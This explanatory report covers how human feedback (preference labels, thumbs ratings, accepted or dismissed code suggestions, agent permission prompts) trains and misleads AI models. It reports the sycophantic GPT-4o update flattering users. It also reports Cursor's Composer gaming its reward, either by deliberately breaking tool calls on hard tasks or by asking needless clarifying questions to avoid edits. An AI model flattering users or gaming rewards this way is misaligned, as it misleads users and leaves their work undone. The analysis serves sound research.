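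Annotators also make mistakes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite earlier estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores. If 90% of people prefer one answer but a fifth of the labels are flipped, the data show a preference of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and the learned gap falls from 2.2 to 1.0.

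Developers often respond by dropping the pairs on which annotators disagree, which has the opposite effect. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and developers keep a pair only if three annotators all agree. All three choose A 21.6% of the time and B 6.4% of the time, so A wins 77% of the pairs that remain. The learned gap is

$$\log\frac{0.6^3}{0.4^3}=3\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

which is exactly three times the correct one. If every gap triples, the ranking of answers stays right. But tripling the rewards is equivalent to cutting RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model to a third. The chatbot moves much further towards a taste that 40% of people don't share.

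The filter also changes which questions remain. It keeps 28% of pairs on which people split 60 to 40, but 86% of those on which they split 95 to 5, so matters of taste become scarce in the training data. The correction that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose for noisy labels doesn't help, because it assumes one answer in each pair is truly better and would treat the 40% minority as mistaken.

Dropping ties exaggerates preferences. If 20% of annotators prefer A, 10% prefer B and 70% see no difference, A wins 67% of the remaining comparisons, a log-odds gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives A 55% of the wins and a log-odds gap of 0.20.

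### Users who leave without rating

Ratings from ordinary users are much scarcer than annotators' labels. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used the coding assistant Cider Chat over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Some users who give no feedback are satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that people often end a conversation once they have what they need. Other users are silent because they have given up on the chatbot. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of developers' messages, and found that developers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, and doesn't prove that bad answers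 drove anyone away. But when a frustrated user does leave, the log also lacks all the feedback that person would have given later, so over time more of the feedback comes from people whom the chatbot already suits.

Reading users' messages recovers some of the feedback that the buttons miss. In the Google study, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% had a positive one, which together provided 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. The model's labels matched human labels in 75% of a checked sample. However, a third of the conversations contained only one user message, so there was no reaction to read.

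The few users who do rate answers can mislead a reward model even if every rating is sincere. Let *u*(*x*) be the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up on an answer *x*, and *d*(*x*) the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. Among the ratings,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{up}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{down}\mid x)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{liked}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{disliked}\mid x)}\times\frac{u(x)}{d(x)}$$

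If *u*/*d* is the same for every answer, the error is constant and the ranking stays correct, even if unhappy users are far more likely to click. The ranking can be wrong when some answers prompt more clicks than others.

For example, suppose 80% of users like a plain answer and 70% like a flattering one. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 1% of the time in both cases. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.5% of the time on the plain answer, but 2% of the time on the flattering one because it puts them in a good mood. The plain answer then gets 67% positive ratings and the flattering one 82%. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the flattering answer, although fewer users like it. Collecting more ratings would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

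### Estimating what silent users thought

Developers can also use actions that people take anyway, such as copying an answer, as feedback. An uncopied answer may still have pleased the user, so this is a positive-unlabelled problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for it, ImplicitRM, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is "active", meaning inclined to act on a good answer. These two conditions give four groups, and developers can use the log to identify only the group that meets both.

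| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disliked, active | No | Yes | No |
| Liked, passive | Yes | No | No |
| Disliked, passive | No | No | No |

The method trains two estimators together. One is the reward model, which estimates the probability *q* that the user likes an answer. The other estimates the probability *t* that the user is active. If liking and activity are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probabilities for an uncopied answer are

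$$\text{liked, passive: }\frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}\qquad \text{disliked, active: }\frac{(1-q)t}{1-qt}\qquad \text{disliked, passive: }\frac{(1-q)(1-t)}{1-qt}$$

In the earlier example of copied answers, users like 40% of both factual and chat answers, but copy 45% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat answers they like. An uncopied factual answer therefore has a 27% chance of being liked, and an uncopied chat answer has a 39% chance. The reward model treats each uncopied factual answer as 27% liked and 73% disliked, and each copied answer as fully liked. The second estimator learns from the active and passive shares in the same way. The method recalculates these shares for every batch as both estimators improve.

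Wang and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss developers would calculate if they knew what every user thought. This condition is demanding, because a developer who already had the correct probabilities would have little need for the method.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, either. Suppose the estimators start with *q* = 0.72 and *t* = 0.25 for factual answers, which also fits the observed copy rate of 18%. The method would then count 66% of the uncopied answers as liked. Adding these to the copied ones gives 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.66 = 0.72, so the estimate of *q* doesn't change. Any *q* and *t* whose product is 18% would also stay the same, so the result depends on the starting point and on what patterns the estimators can represent.

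### How well ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which every answer had an explicit label, and hid some of the labels to simulate users who give no feedback. They split the labels at the median into "liked" and "disliked". The labels are helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback, and measures of how harmful an answer is in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows R² on test data with the true labels, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

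| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative PU learning | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM without the liked, passive group | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM with the activity estimator frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

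The full method did best on all three datasets, and removing either component made it worse. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which of the two reduced versions is which. The labels here follow the text.)

Removing the liked, passive group makes every uncopied answer count as disliked, so the reward model's loss becomes identical to the one in the first row. Yet R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.68, compared with 0.55 in the first row. Some of the method's advantage over the simplest approach therefore probably comes from tuning or other training details. Its lead of 0.03 to 0.05 over the best earlier methods is a more reliable estimate of what the method adds.

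The simulation was also easier than real use. Simulated users were always active when they liked an answer and active half the time when they didn't, which breaks the theory's assumption that activity and liking are independent. The researchers then hid or revealed likes at random until the desired share was visible. By this description, every liked answer had the same chance of a positive label, so the experiments don't test the case that motivated the method, in which people copy facts but not jokes. No disliked answer received a positive label, although real users sometimes copy bad answers.

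The method helped most when few likes were visible. On UltraFeedback, it beat treating silence as dislike by about 0.65 when 10% of likes were visible and by 0.10 when 90% were. This is encouraging for real logs, but the thumbs ratings in the Google study covered far fewer than 10% of turns.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two small chatbots, then had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether their answers to harmful requests were safe. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

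| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method tested | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The other chatbot, Qwen3-4B, also did best with ImplicitRM, scoring 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so the scores don't show whether the chatbots also became less willing to answer harmless questions.

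### X-ray reports and AI judges

Radiologists' reports have a similar gap, because a report may leave out a problem that is visible on the X-ray. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists re-read a set of X-rays. The original reports omitted 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs, 21 of 55 cases of partly collapsed lung and 14 of 32 cases of enlarged heart. These rates may be somewhat high, because a case counted if either radiologist thought the problem was probably present.

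To train a model that writes such reports, Kobayashi and colleagues create two versions of a draft, one that mentions a given problem and one that doesn't. If the original report doesn't mention the problem, ordinary DPO would prefer the version that omits it. Their method instead treats the missing mention as unlabelled and applies the PU risk formula to the DPO loss. When they randomly deleted up to 30% of true mentions, a model trained with their method still reported 76% to 77% of the real problems. With ordinary DPO, the share fell steadily. They gave their method the correct class prior in this test.

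On real reports, the correction didn't help with enlarged hearts, the problem with the highest omission rate, because the method assumes that omissions are random. A statistical test showed that radiologists had not omitted these cases at random. Earlier research suggests one reason is that doctors in intensive care often order an X-ray only to check the position of a tube or other device.

Zhang and colleagues apply positive-unlabeled (PU) learning to language models that judge other models' answers. People check a small share of the AI judge's verdicts, and the comparisons they confirm are the positive examples. For each comparison, the method calculates the difference between numerical representations of the two answers. If the difference looks unlike those in the confirmed comparisons, the method reverses the AI judge's verdict.

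The method helped a weak judge, Mistral-7B, most, raising its agreement with people by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the type of question. With Qwen2.5-7B, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 6.9, and a third judge lost 12 points on one small set of questions. The method also leaves out ties, so it can't detect when a judge favors one of two answers that people consider equal.

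### Complaints in the conversation

Users who never click a feedback button often explain what was wrong in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Positive feedback was rare, and some users praised the chatbot for complying with a harmful request. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward such compliance.

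Liu and colleagues then tested whether this feedback improves training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old prompts, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt and the user's complaint, and trained small models on those answers. They also tried KTO, the method for single verdicts, on the users' positive and negative reactions. The table shows results for Vicuna-7B with conversations from WildChat, a public collection. MT-Bench consists of short questions, and WildBench of longer, harder ones.

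| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Users' reactions, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on short questions and the worst on hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did badly on the hard questions because WildBench users say clearly what they want, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows their instructions less closely.

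They conclude that user feedback is a noisy signal, but some of the noise probably came from the program that detected the feedback. In the conversations they labelled by hand, the program found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The models were also small and old, so the results may not hold for current chatbots.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation was at fault. They inserted four kinds of error, one at a time, into 500 good answers and asked models to improve the 2,000 faulty versions, with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% and 78%. In a smaller test, even telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the share of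 errors fixed, by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. A rejection is therefore worth keeping even if the user gives no reason.

An AI judge often missed these improvements. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It tended to favour changes in style over corrections. If AI judges miss the same errors as the models they evaluate, a developer who relies on those judges could wrongly conclude that users' rejections are useless and stop collecting them.

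The evidence from real conversations is weaker than that from inserted errors. Another AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed well with people on inserted errors but only slightly better than chance on real conversations. The study also tested revisions of single answers, not training. Only 48% of the real complaints seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not a bad answer for other people.

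### The GPT-4o update

A company can record rejections and still train on the wrong signal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

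The data included thumbs-down ratings, so it was not limited to answers people accepted. But a rating mostly reflects how an answer feels at the time, and few people are likely to reject an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

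Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage were positive. These tests relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training, so they were likely to share its bias. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to release the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

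The case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory of past conversations, and it has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. Its account was also an early assessment, written within days of the withdrawal.

Later evidence from another company is similar. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Any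 thumbs-up they gave before regretting it would still count as approval.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good. Asking people again after a few weeks could reveal some regrets, but it would miss anyone who had stopped using the chatbot by then.

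## Accepted and dismissed suggestions in coding assistants

Few chatbot users rate an answer, but programmers react to a coding assistant's suggestions as part of their work. The assistant proposes code while the programmer types, and the programmer presses one key to accept it, presses another to dismiss it, or keeps typing. Some companies train on these reactions within hours. They have also published accounts of what went wrong when their training data lacked rejections or examples of when to do nothing.

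### Cursor's reward for suggestions

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it if the model is confident enough. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward that trains it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

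$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximizes reward will show a suggestion only above that threshold. For a different threshold θ, the rewards would be 1 − θ for an accepted suggestion and −θ for a dismissed one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

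If Cursor had kept only the accepted suggestions, every suggestion in the data would have had a reward of 0.75. Showing a suggestion would then always look better than showing nothing, even if programmers accepted that kind only 1% of the time. Keeping the rejections but scoring them as 0 would not help, because a suggestion with acceptance probability *p* would still have a positive expected reward of 0.75*p*.

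Davis and Recht's argument for discarding rejections still holds for coding assistants, but it leads to the wrong goal. Training on accepted outputs alone raises the chance that a request ends in an acceptance. That goal never favors showing nothing, because showing nothing can't end in an acceptance. The harm from interrupting people appears only in the rejections.

The training uses a policy-gradient method, which needs suggestions from the current model. Cursor therefore keeps releasing new versions to users, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next step. Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The post gives no margins of error and doesn't describe how Cursor made the comparison.

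### Failures that training ignored

Cursor trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in a similar way and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two occasions when the model learned to avoid penalties instead of doing the work.

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training. The model then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and treating them as negative.

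In policy-gradient training, discarding an output has the same effect as giving it the baseline reward, so a model can learn a behaviour that never earns a reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, the baseline is 0, and broken calls are discarded. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, valid attempts earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls. On a task with an 80% success rate, valid attempts earn 0.6 on average, and broken calls become less likely as valid ones become more likely. The model therefore learns to break its calls mainly on hard tasks.

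In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though it hasn't published the new formula.

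Tab also receives zero reward when it makes no suggestion. This works well because a Tab user hasn't asked for anything, so silence does little harm. A Composer user, however, has asked for a change, and a needless question leaves it undone. Zero is a reasonable reward for inaction only when inaction leaves the user about as well off as before.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, measures what happens when training ignores work that users disliked. The team collected conversations between senior engineers and a coding assistant, and used a language model to judge each user's reaction to the previous response. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of reactions were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. The team then trained a model to imitate the assistant's responses, giving different weights to those that drew a negative reaction.

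| Weight on disliked responses | Average score on three coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as neutral ones) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |

Discarding the disliked responses produced a worse model than imitating them, probably because even a response that annoys the user contains a lot of competent work. The scores don't change smoothly with the weight, so 0.8 may not be the best value elsewhere. Training against the disliked responses, with a version of KTO that scores each stretch of a conversation separately, worked better than any reweighting. It raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. These figures compare the best version of each model, so they may overstate the performance of both.

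### Teaching a model to leave code alone

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, completes the current line and also suggests the programmer's next edit. GitHub explained in a 2025 post that it first tried to train the next-edit model on pull requests, which omit abandoned edits and contain almost no cases where the right action is to change nothing. Despite having few such examples to learn from, the model too often suggested no edit. Pull requests also show only finished code, so the model tended not to edit a line that somebody was still typing. GitHub replaced the pull requests with recordings of volunteers' editing sessions.

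When GitHub later worked on having Copilot suggest edits far from the cursor, an early model made suggestions too often. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes training the model to predict where in a file the programmer would go next. The data had far fewer examples of staying put than of jumping, and early testers found the constant suggestions distracting. Adding examples where the programmer should stay put, such as when a name was only half typed, made the model more accurate at predicting both.

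In a trial with users, the amount of code written with next-edit suggestions rose by 23%, but people rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Duvvur and colleagues then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for predicting where the cursor went. This largely avoids the selective-labels problem, because programmers move the cursor whether or not they see a suggestion. Cursor movement is still an imperfect substitute for an explicit acceptance or rejection, since seeing a suggestion can lead the programmer to move the cursor there.

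*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes the single model that Copilot now uses for all these kinds of edit. In the first stage of training, "no edit" was the right output for 45% of the 17,454 examples. In the first round of reinforcement learning, it was the right output for 21% of about 66,000 examples, and on those no-edit examples the model earned 1 for doing nothing and 0 for any edit. If the reference answer was an edit and the model did nothing, an AI judge decided whether that was acceptable. Treating ambiguous cases leniently produced models that did better with real users.

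The team also used past rejections to test new models. It collected equal numbers of cases where programmers had accepted and rejected an earlier model's suggestion, and checked how often a new model would make no suggestion. Before reinforcement learning, the model made no suggestion 1.59 times as often in the rejected cases as in the accepted ones, and afterwards 2.23 times as often. With a log of only accepted suggestions, the team could have counted the wanted suggestions a new model would drop, but not the unwanted ones it would avoid. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, since the team had tuned its AI judge on the same cases.

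### Dismissed and ignored suggestions

Gong and colleagues count how many suggestions each user sees, accepts, explicitly dismisses, and ignores, meaning neither accepts nor dismisses. Only a dismissal is a rejection in the strict sense, because a programmer may ignore a suggestion without reading it. (In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, people can also accept part of a suggestion, which is a mixed verdict.)

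Dismissals are rare. With the new model, programmers dismissed 1.7% of the suggestions that appeared as grey text and 5.3% of those that appeared in other forms, such as a side-by-side comparison. Even if they accepted a third of all suggestions, they would have ignored more than ten for every one they dismissed. If a developer labels every unaccepted suggestion "rejected" in the training data, most of those labels will therefore be on suggestions that programmers ignored.

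The team tested its changes by assigning users at random to different versions of Copilot. The table shows the percentage change per user, with 95% margins of error. "Characters kept" means accepted characters that the programmer hadn't undone after 30 seconds.

| Change tested | Dismissed | Accepted | Characters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model in place of two older ones | +12.2 ± 12.2 | +2.9 ± 7.5 | −13.3 ± 7.5 |
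| New model plus four changes to the editor software | −10.1 ± 9.9 | +4.4 ± 7.4 | −3.3 ± 5.7 |
| One of those software changes, same model | −22.4 ± 8.9 | −1.5 ± 5.9 | +1.4 ± 5.8 |

The 10.1% fall in dismissals is the main quality improvement the team reports for the final system, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value is 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment reported 12 measures, and checking more measures makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of measures, which lowers it to about 0.004, and the result does not meet that. The team also tried 24 candidate models and reported the winners' results from the same experiments it used to choose them, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

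The 22.4% fall in dismissals is much more certain. It happened when the software stopped showing ignored suggestions again in a different form after the cursor moved, not because the suggested code got better. Acceptances did not change significantly. Many of the earlier dismissals were probably of suggestions that programmers had already ignored once.

### Withholding suggestions

GitHub and Cursor both achieved their improvements partly by showing fewer suggestions. The table compares three updates to Copilot's next-edit model in 2025, as GitHub reported them, with Cursor's new Tab model. Multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate gives a rough estimate of the change in accepted suggestions, assuming that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept.

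| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In the last three updates, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

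A separate filter can do the same job without retraining the main model. In 2022, Parth Thakkar discovered that Copilot scored each suggestion using 11 features, including the programming language and the response to the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when a suggestion saves time. It is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above

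$$p^*=\frac{\text{time to check it}+\text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code unaided}-\text{time to edit it once accepted}}$$

Suppose a suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 4 seconds to check, and accepting it replaces 30 seconds of writing with 10 seconds of editing. The threshold is then the 5 seconds spent divided by the 20 seconds saved, or 25%, the same as in Cursor's simplified reward. If the suggestion took 12 seconds to check, the threshold would be 65%. Ideally, each suggestion would have its own threshold, but checking times proved too hard to predict, so the researchers hid suggestions based only on their predicted chance of acceptance.

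The filter's training data covered two weeks of use by 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions. Continuing to type counted as a rejection, so the filter predicts non-acceptance. At one setting, it would have hidden 25% of suggestions, 95% of which programmers hadn't accepted. At a more aggressive setting, it would have hidden 53%, of which they hadn't accepted 91%.

These accuracy figures understate the loss. Programmers accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions. The aggressive filter would hide 529, including 46 of the accepted ones, or about a fifth of the suggestions programmers wanted. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%. The paper estimates 45.6% because its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. The milder setting would hide only 6% of the accepted suggestions and raise the rate to about 28%.

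Mozannar and colleagues could count these losses because Copilot had shown the suggestions and recorded the responses. Once a filter is in use, nobody judges the suggestions it hides. If the main model later became much better at database queries, for example, a filter trained on old responses might keep hiding its query suggestions, and the log would contain no evidence of the mistake. Inverse-propensity weighting can't correct this, because the hidden suggestions had no chance of being shown, just as applicants below a lender's strict cut-off have no chance of getting a loan.

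A filter that uses the response to the previous suggestion could get stuck hiding suggestions. A rejection lowers the score of the next suggestion, and if the filter hides that one, the programmer can't accept it and bring the score back up. Training the main model to withhold suggestions, as Cursor does, causes a milder version of the problem, because a model that almost never makes a certain kind of suggestion gets almost no feedback on it.

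Random approval does little harm here, because an unwanted suggestion takes only a few seconds of attention. If an assistant showed a random 1% of the suggestions it would otherwise hide, 10,000 of those shown would be enough to estimate the acceptance rate of hidden suggestions to within about half a percentage point. A product with hundreds of millions of requests a day could collect that many quickly. The assistant's developers can also compare a hidden suggestion with what the programmer typed next. A match shows the suggestion would have been useful, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it wouldn't have been, because there is often more than one good way to write the code.

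### What a dismissal can mean

The simplest explanation for a dismissal is that the code is wrong. The programmer may also dismiss correct code that would be useful later but is a distraction now, or code that appears just as they start typing something else. Mozannar and colleagues add that a rejected suggestion can still be useful, for example by giving the programmer an idea.

Whether programmers accept a suggestion seems to depend heavily on what they are doing at the time. In earlier work by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. Adding these labels to the usual logs raised a model's accuracy at predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. Some of the gain may be artificial, since the programmers knew what they had decided when they chose the labels. Still, an ordinary log does not record whether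 someone was reading documentation or thinking about a different function, so two identical suggestions can get opposite verdicts for reasons that no model could learn from the log.

The speed at which a suggestion appears affects whether programmers get to accept or dismiss it. When Gong and colleagues kept the same model but used a slower method to generate its output, suggestions took 11% longer to appear. Programmers saw 8.4% fewer suggestions and accepted 7.9% fewer, so the acceptance rate hardly changed. The delay probably caused more suggestions to go out of date before they could appear.

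Even acceptances can be accidental. In a small survey of Copilot users at Microsoft, six of the 16 people who commented on problems described trouble with the editor, including suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key. Someone who presses Tab to indent a line may accept a suggestion without meaning to.

Longer conversations give a developer enough detail to at least try to separate fair complaints from unfair ones, which a keystroke dismissing a suggestion does not. The Qwen Team used a language model to label reactions by what the user felt and whether the complaint was reasonable. It labelled a reaction negative but unreasonable if the user objected even though the assistant had followed its instructions correctly.

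How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the model is being trained to do. A dismissal is a good label for training it when to show a suggestion, because the programmer didn't want the interruption, whatever the reason. It's a poor label for training it what code to write, since a model that treats badly timed suggestions as wrong code may start proposing worse code.

### Acceptance or survival

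Acceptance is also a flawed target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A programmer is more likely to accept one correct line than ten lines that contain a mistake.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 164 programming problems. They took the correct solution to each, cut it off at every possible point, and had a model trained on acceptances choose the version it predicted programmers would be most likely to accept. When the program already contained at least one line of the solution, the model chose a version that ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it chose only the first token, which is often a single word. This preference may come partly from the training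 data, if Copilot had mostly shown short suggestions.

GitHub therefore began to measure accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested code that programmers accept and keep. This helps identify some bad acceptances, such as an accidental Tab that the programmer immediately undoes. When Copilot's new model replaced the older ones without any changes to the editor software, the number of accepted suggestions held steady but programmers kept 13% fewer characters, a problem that counting acceptances alone had missed.

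However, counting characters rewards length. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong completions padded with comments, and the company had to penalize unnecessary comments. Even unpadded, longer suggestions can raise the number of characters kept when programmers keep the same share of each. Measuring the share kept would avoid this, but it could favour short suggestions again, so neither measure is reliable alone.

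Survival also depends on when it is measured. Copilot's experiments measure it after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes, long enough to catch a change of mind but too short to reveal most bugs. For Composer, Cursor measures whether an agent's edit persists in the codebase. Jackson and colleagues report a 2.28% improvement in a trial, along with 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, but they don't specify how long an edit must last to count. Survival is closer to an outcome than acceptance is, but it still depends on what people notice, and code with a hidden fault can survive for months.

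Dismissed code never enters the program, so it can't survive there. But programmers may dismiss a suggestion and then write nearly the same code, and the assistant's developer can discover this only by keeping the text of the dismissed suggestion.

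## Human refusals of AI agents' actions

Programmers can usually delete a bad code suggestion they've accepted before it does any harm, but an AI agent that runs a command, sends an email or buys a plane ticket may do harm at once. Many agents therefore ask a person for approval first. The answers form another record of human approvals and refusals, and only a few percent of them are refusals.

A request usually works like this:

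1. The language model writes a tool call, which names a tool, such as an email program, and supplies its inputs.
2. The software that connects the model to the tool checks the call against a set of rules. Some calls go ahead, some are forbidden, and others need permission.
3. If the call needs permission, the software pauses and shows it to the user, who can allow it once, allow all similar calls from then on, or refuse.
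4. After a refusal, the software sends the model a message to that effect, and the model often tries another way.

The rules can also cover everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a system in which people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

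The log covers only the calls that people saw. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start with permission prompts turned off. Calls in those sessions run without anyone approving or rejecting them, so a developer who counts them as approvals would mislabel them.

### How much a refusal reveals

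Suppose 2% of the actions an agent requests are bad. The reviewer pays attention to 30% of requests and approves the rest without reading them. When attentive, the reviewer refuses 90% of bad actions and 2% of good ones. Out of 10,000 requests, we would expect these results:

| | Bad | Good | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 146 | 9,741 | 9,887 | 1.5% |
| Refused | 54 | 59 | 113 | 48% |
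| All requests | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

An approval lowers the chance that an action is bad from 2% to about 1.5%, multiplying the odds by 0.73. A refusal raises the chance from 2% to about 48%, multiplying the odds by 45.

The factor of 45 is 0.9 divided by 0.02, so it doesn't depend on how often the reviewer pays attention. If the reviewer read every request, a refusal would still mean a 48% chance of a bad action, but an approval would lower the chance to 0.2%. Inattention makes refusals rarer and approvals less informative, but it doesn't make refusals less reliable as long as inattentive reviewers approve everything.

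Deleting the refusals would shrink this log by only about 1%, but it would remove every record of the reviewer objecting. However, slightly more than half of the refused actions were good, so a refusal is a strong reason to check an action but doesn't prove it was bad.

### Approval rates and habituation

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. But people may also reject more plans because plans are more often wrong, or because asking for a new one is easy.

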